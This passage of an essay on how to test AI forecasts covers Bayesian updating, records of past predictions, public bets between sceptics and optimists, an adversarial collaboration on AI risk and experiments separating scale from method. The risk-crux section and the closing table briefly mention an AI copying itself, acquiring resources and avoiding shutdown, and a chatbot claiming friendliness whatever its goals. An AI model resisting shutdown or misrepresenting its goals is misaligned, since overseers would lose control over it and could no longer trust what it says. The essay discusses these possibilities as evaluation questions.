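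Sarma and colleagues want governments to make similar commitments. They suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

### What one result is worth

Suppose the optimist gives the bookkeeping model an 80% chance of passing, and the sceptic gives it 10%. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the optimist's favour. An observer who thought the two views equally likely should then raise the probability of the optimist's view from 50% to about 89%.

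If the model fails, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, so the same observer should favour the sceptic by 4.5 to 1. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure here because the sceptic was more confident than the optimist.

Observers who start from different odds can still disagree after a pass. Someone who had favoured the sceptic by 20 to 1 would still do so, but by only 2.5 to 1, which is a large change.

If both had given a pass a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay where they were.

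Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several passes overstates the evidence if the passes have a common cause. Three independent passes, each with a ratio of 8, would favour the optimist by 512 to 1, but if one model passes three similar bookkeeping tests, the second and third add little evidence.

### How dated forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd concludes that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

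Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
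| The same | Todd | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

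Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about the two benchmarks but still underestimated the results. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes his errors partly to not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

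These misses are good evidence against anyone who confidently expected slow progress. But a single fast period can make many forecasts wrong at once, so the six misses are not six separate refutations. Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

Taylor found nearly the opposite for predictions about 2025, most of which were too high. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judges false in the relevant sense. Someone else predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%.

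The two reviews cover different periods and different people. Taylor picked out notable predictions, and warns that people who make such predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. LEAP asked everyone on its panel the same questions, including people with no bold prediction to announce, so it is a better guide to what informed people expected.

A forecast can also overestimate the pace of progress and still be close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised this to about 75%. They got the first figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median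 was 84%, so the grade depends partly on a method they chose after the results came in.

Vague wording gives forecasters who grade themselves even more freedom. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Anyone can agree that AGI had not arrived by then, but his summary of the year also calls GPT-5 "underwhelming", which depends on the judge. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of an influential essay that predicted rapid progress, reduces this freedom by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

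### Bets between sceptics and optimists

Two people who bet against each other must agree on the wording and the judge, so neither can change the definition alone. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt made such a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of a bet that Litt will judge. Besiroglu wins if, in March 2030, AI can produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. The AI must work without detailed guidance and use at most $100,000 of computation per paper.

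According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu bet $250 and Litt bet $750. These stakes favour Litt only if AI's chance of success is below 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that Litt wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. He conceded in early August, soon after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems.

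Litt changed his forecast and conceded the bet before any AI had met its terms. His concession is still good evidence of how an informed sceptic judged the results, because it cost him money.

Litt's reasons do not fully support either side. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks models do high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics. He also thinks they still lack many skills that mathematicians use, but are so superhuman in other ways that they can do without those skills. So a sceptic can be right that models lack an ingredient but still be mistaken in thinking the result requires it.

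The Riemann hypothesis is a problem in number theory, but its proof in November would not have met the terms either. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. Litt had written during the original negotiations that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was unlikely to produce one alone. Both sides therefore expected a joint proof, so it should barely move the odds between them.

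The best-known bet is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
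| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Even if it can do all the tasks in the first two groups, he would need two from the last. The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those stakes, the bet favours Marcus unless Brundage's chance of winning is above about 91% (10/11), so Marcus's acceptance reveals little about how confident he is.

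The terms address several of the usual excuses. A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will judge the tasks. One system need not do everything, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges can credit an ability that nobody has demonstrated if demonstrating it would take modest resources, such as a million dollars of compute and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The two men also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The weak point is wording such as "Nobel-caliber", which leaves a lot to the panel's judgment.

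Soon after the bet, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". This is his own count and may be low. Taylor had already judged that AI at the end of 2025 could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten. The panel's deadline to decide is after the end of 2027.

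*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's optimism about AGI. Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply. Both predictions are falsifiable, and the first failed. But someone who keeps making such predictions and concedes nothing when they fail is protecting the general claim behind them from counterevidence.

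### A search for what would change people's minds

Bets work when two people already know what they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament revealed large differences between experts and general forecasters. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which opponents worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

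The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a study with 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. For each crux, they forecast how likely the event in question was and how they would estimate the risk if it happened.

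Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best near-term cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

A good question can leave such a gap open, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose a concerned person at 20% would go to 25% if evaluators found this ability and to 10% if they did not, while a sceptic at 0.1% would go to 1% or 0.05%. Each person's starting estimate has to be the average of their two later ones, weighted by how likely that person thinks each result is, so the concerned person must give the finding a 67% chance and the sceptic about 5%. The finding would therefore be strong evidence about whose picture of the next few years was better. Yet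 it would widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24, because the concerned person's estimate would rise by more points than the sceptic's. If evaluators did not find the ability, the gap would shrink to about 10 points.

The sceptic in this example accepts that a dangerous ability might appear but thinks people would cope with it, and a test of abilities cannot settle whether they would. The two real groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, with a median of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. So much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

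Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem in the wider debate over when AGI will arrive. Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Separating scale from other causes

A successful forecast of fast progress does not show that scale caused it. Todd names four sources of progress that he had expected to continue: training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time, and better software around the model. All four did continue, so his record does not show how much each contributed.

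The Marcus–Brundage bet has the same limitation because it does not restrict how the systems work. If a neural network combined with hand-written rules did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet but could still be right that networks alone are not enough.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate, or about how it used Lean, a program that checks proofs. He writes that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or could owe its success to Lean and to artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to check. He is right that the results alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but for the same reason they cannot support his view that progress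 depends on symbolic methods.

To measure the effect of scale, developers would have to change only the compute and keep the architecture, data mix and training method fixed. They would need several runs at each size, because results near a threshold can depend on the random seed. To measure the effect of better methods, they could train models with a 2022 method and a 2026 method on the same compute budget. If the newer method did far better, scale could not explain the difference.

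The most useful experiment varies the proposed ingredient and the compute together. In the bookkeeping dispute, the ingredient is the ability to update weights during the month. Researchers would train a small and a large network, then test each with fixed weights and with updates. Here are two possible sets of results, in companies passed out of 50:

| If the truth is that... | Small, fixed weights | Large, fixed weights | Small, with updates | Large, with updates |
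|---|---|---|---|---|
| scale can replace the ingredient | 5 | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| scale helps only with the ingredient | 5 | 7 | 20 | 43 |

The last column is almost the same in both rows. If a company released only the large system with updates, the product would be impressive either way, and outsiders could not tell from its score which position was right. The second column shows which is right, at least up to the size tested.

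Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by removing the rules, the memory or the proof checker from a successful hybrid and measuring how much worse it does. They should retrain the remaining network before testing it, since training with a calculator does little to make a network learn arithmetic. They should also give it the computation that the removed part would have used. Otherwise the part will seem more essential than it is.

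An optimist could object that the reduced system was too small, but must then set a compute limit for the objection to be testable. A sceptic could object that the network had learned the ingredient itself, which partly concedes that training can supply it. Researchers can check the sceptic's objection by looking for the mechanism inside the network and disabling it, as others did with OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board.

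Such experiments are expensive at the largest scale, and the companies that can afford them have little commercial reason to deliberately train a weaker model. Smaller versions are cheaper, but applying their results to large models requires extrapolation.

### Observations that would count against each position

The same kind of evidence would count against the alarmed and the reassured as against the optimist and the sceptic, though more of it concerns how AI behaves and how well people control it. Each entry below assumes the person has stated the relevant test, limit or probability beforehand.

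| Observation | Counts against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With the method and data fixed, scores on the chosen test stay at chance up to the agreed compute limit | Optimist | Scale did not supply the ability within the promised range |
| A new method produces nearly all of a gain that an optimist had credited to compute | Optimist | The old method would not have got there on the same budget |
| A system without the proposed ingredient passes the chosen test on new questions | Sceptic | The ability did not require the ingredient |
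| A hybrid does equally well after researchers remove the ingredient and retrain it | Sceptic | The ingredient was not doing essential work |
| Evaluators with full access find no model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 | Alarmed people who thought this likely | They expected the ability to have appeared |
| Safety methods developed on weak models keep working, unchanged, on much stronger ones | Alarmed people who expected them to fail | Lessons from weaker systems are carrying over |
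| A model crosses a danger threshold without the warning period that continuous scores were supposed to give | Reassured people who relied on early warning | Partial scores did not reveal the danger in time |
| A serious fault persists through several generations of models despite real efforts to fix it | Reassured people who expected gradual correction | People noticed the problem and could not solve it |
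| A larger model gains an ability that nobody had named | None | Optimists expect some new abilities, and sceptics deny only particular ones |
| A model fails a question that most people find easy | None | An optimist can expect today's models to fail, and so can a sceptic |
| One metric shows a jump and another shows a smooth rise | None | Nearly any improvement can produce both |
| A chatbot says that it is friendly | None | Developers train chatbots to say so, whatever their goals |
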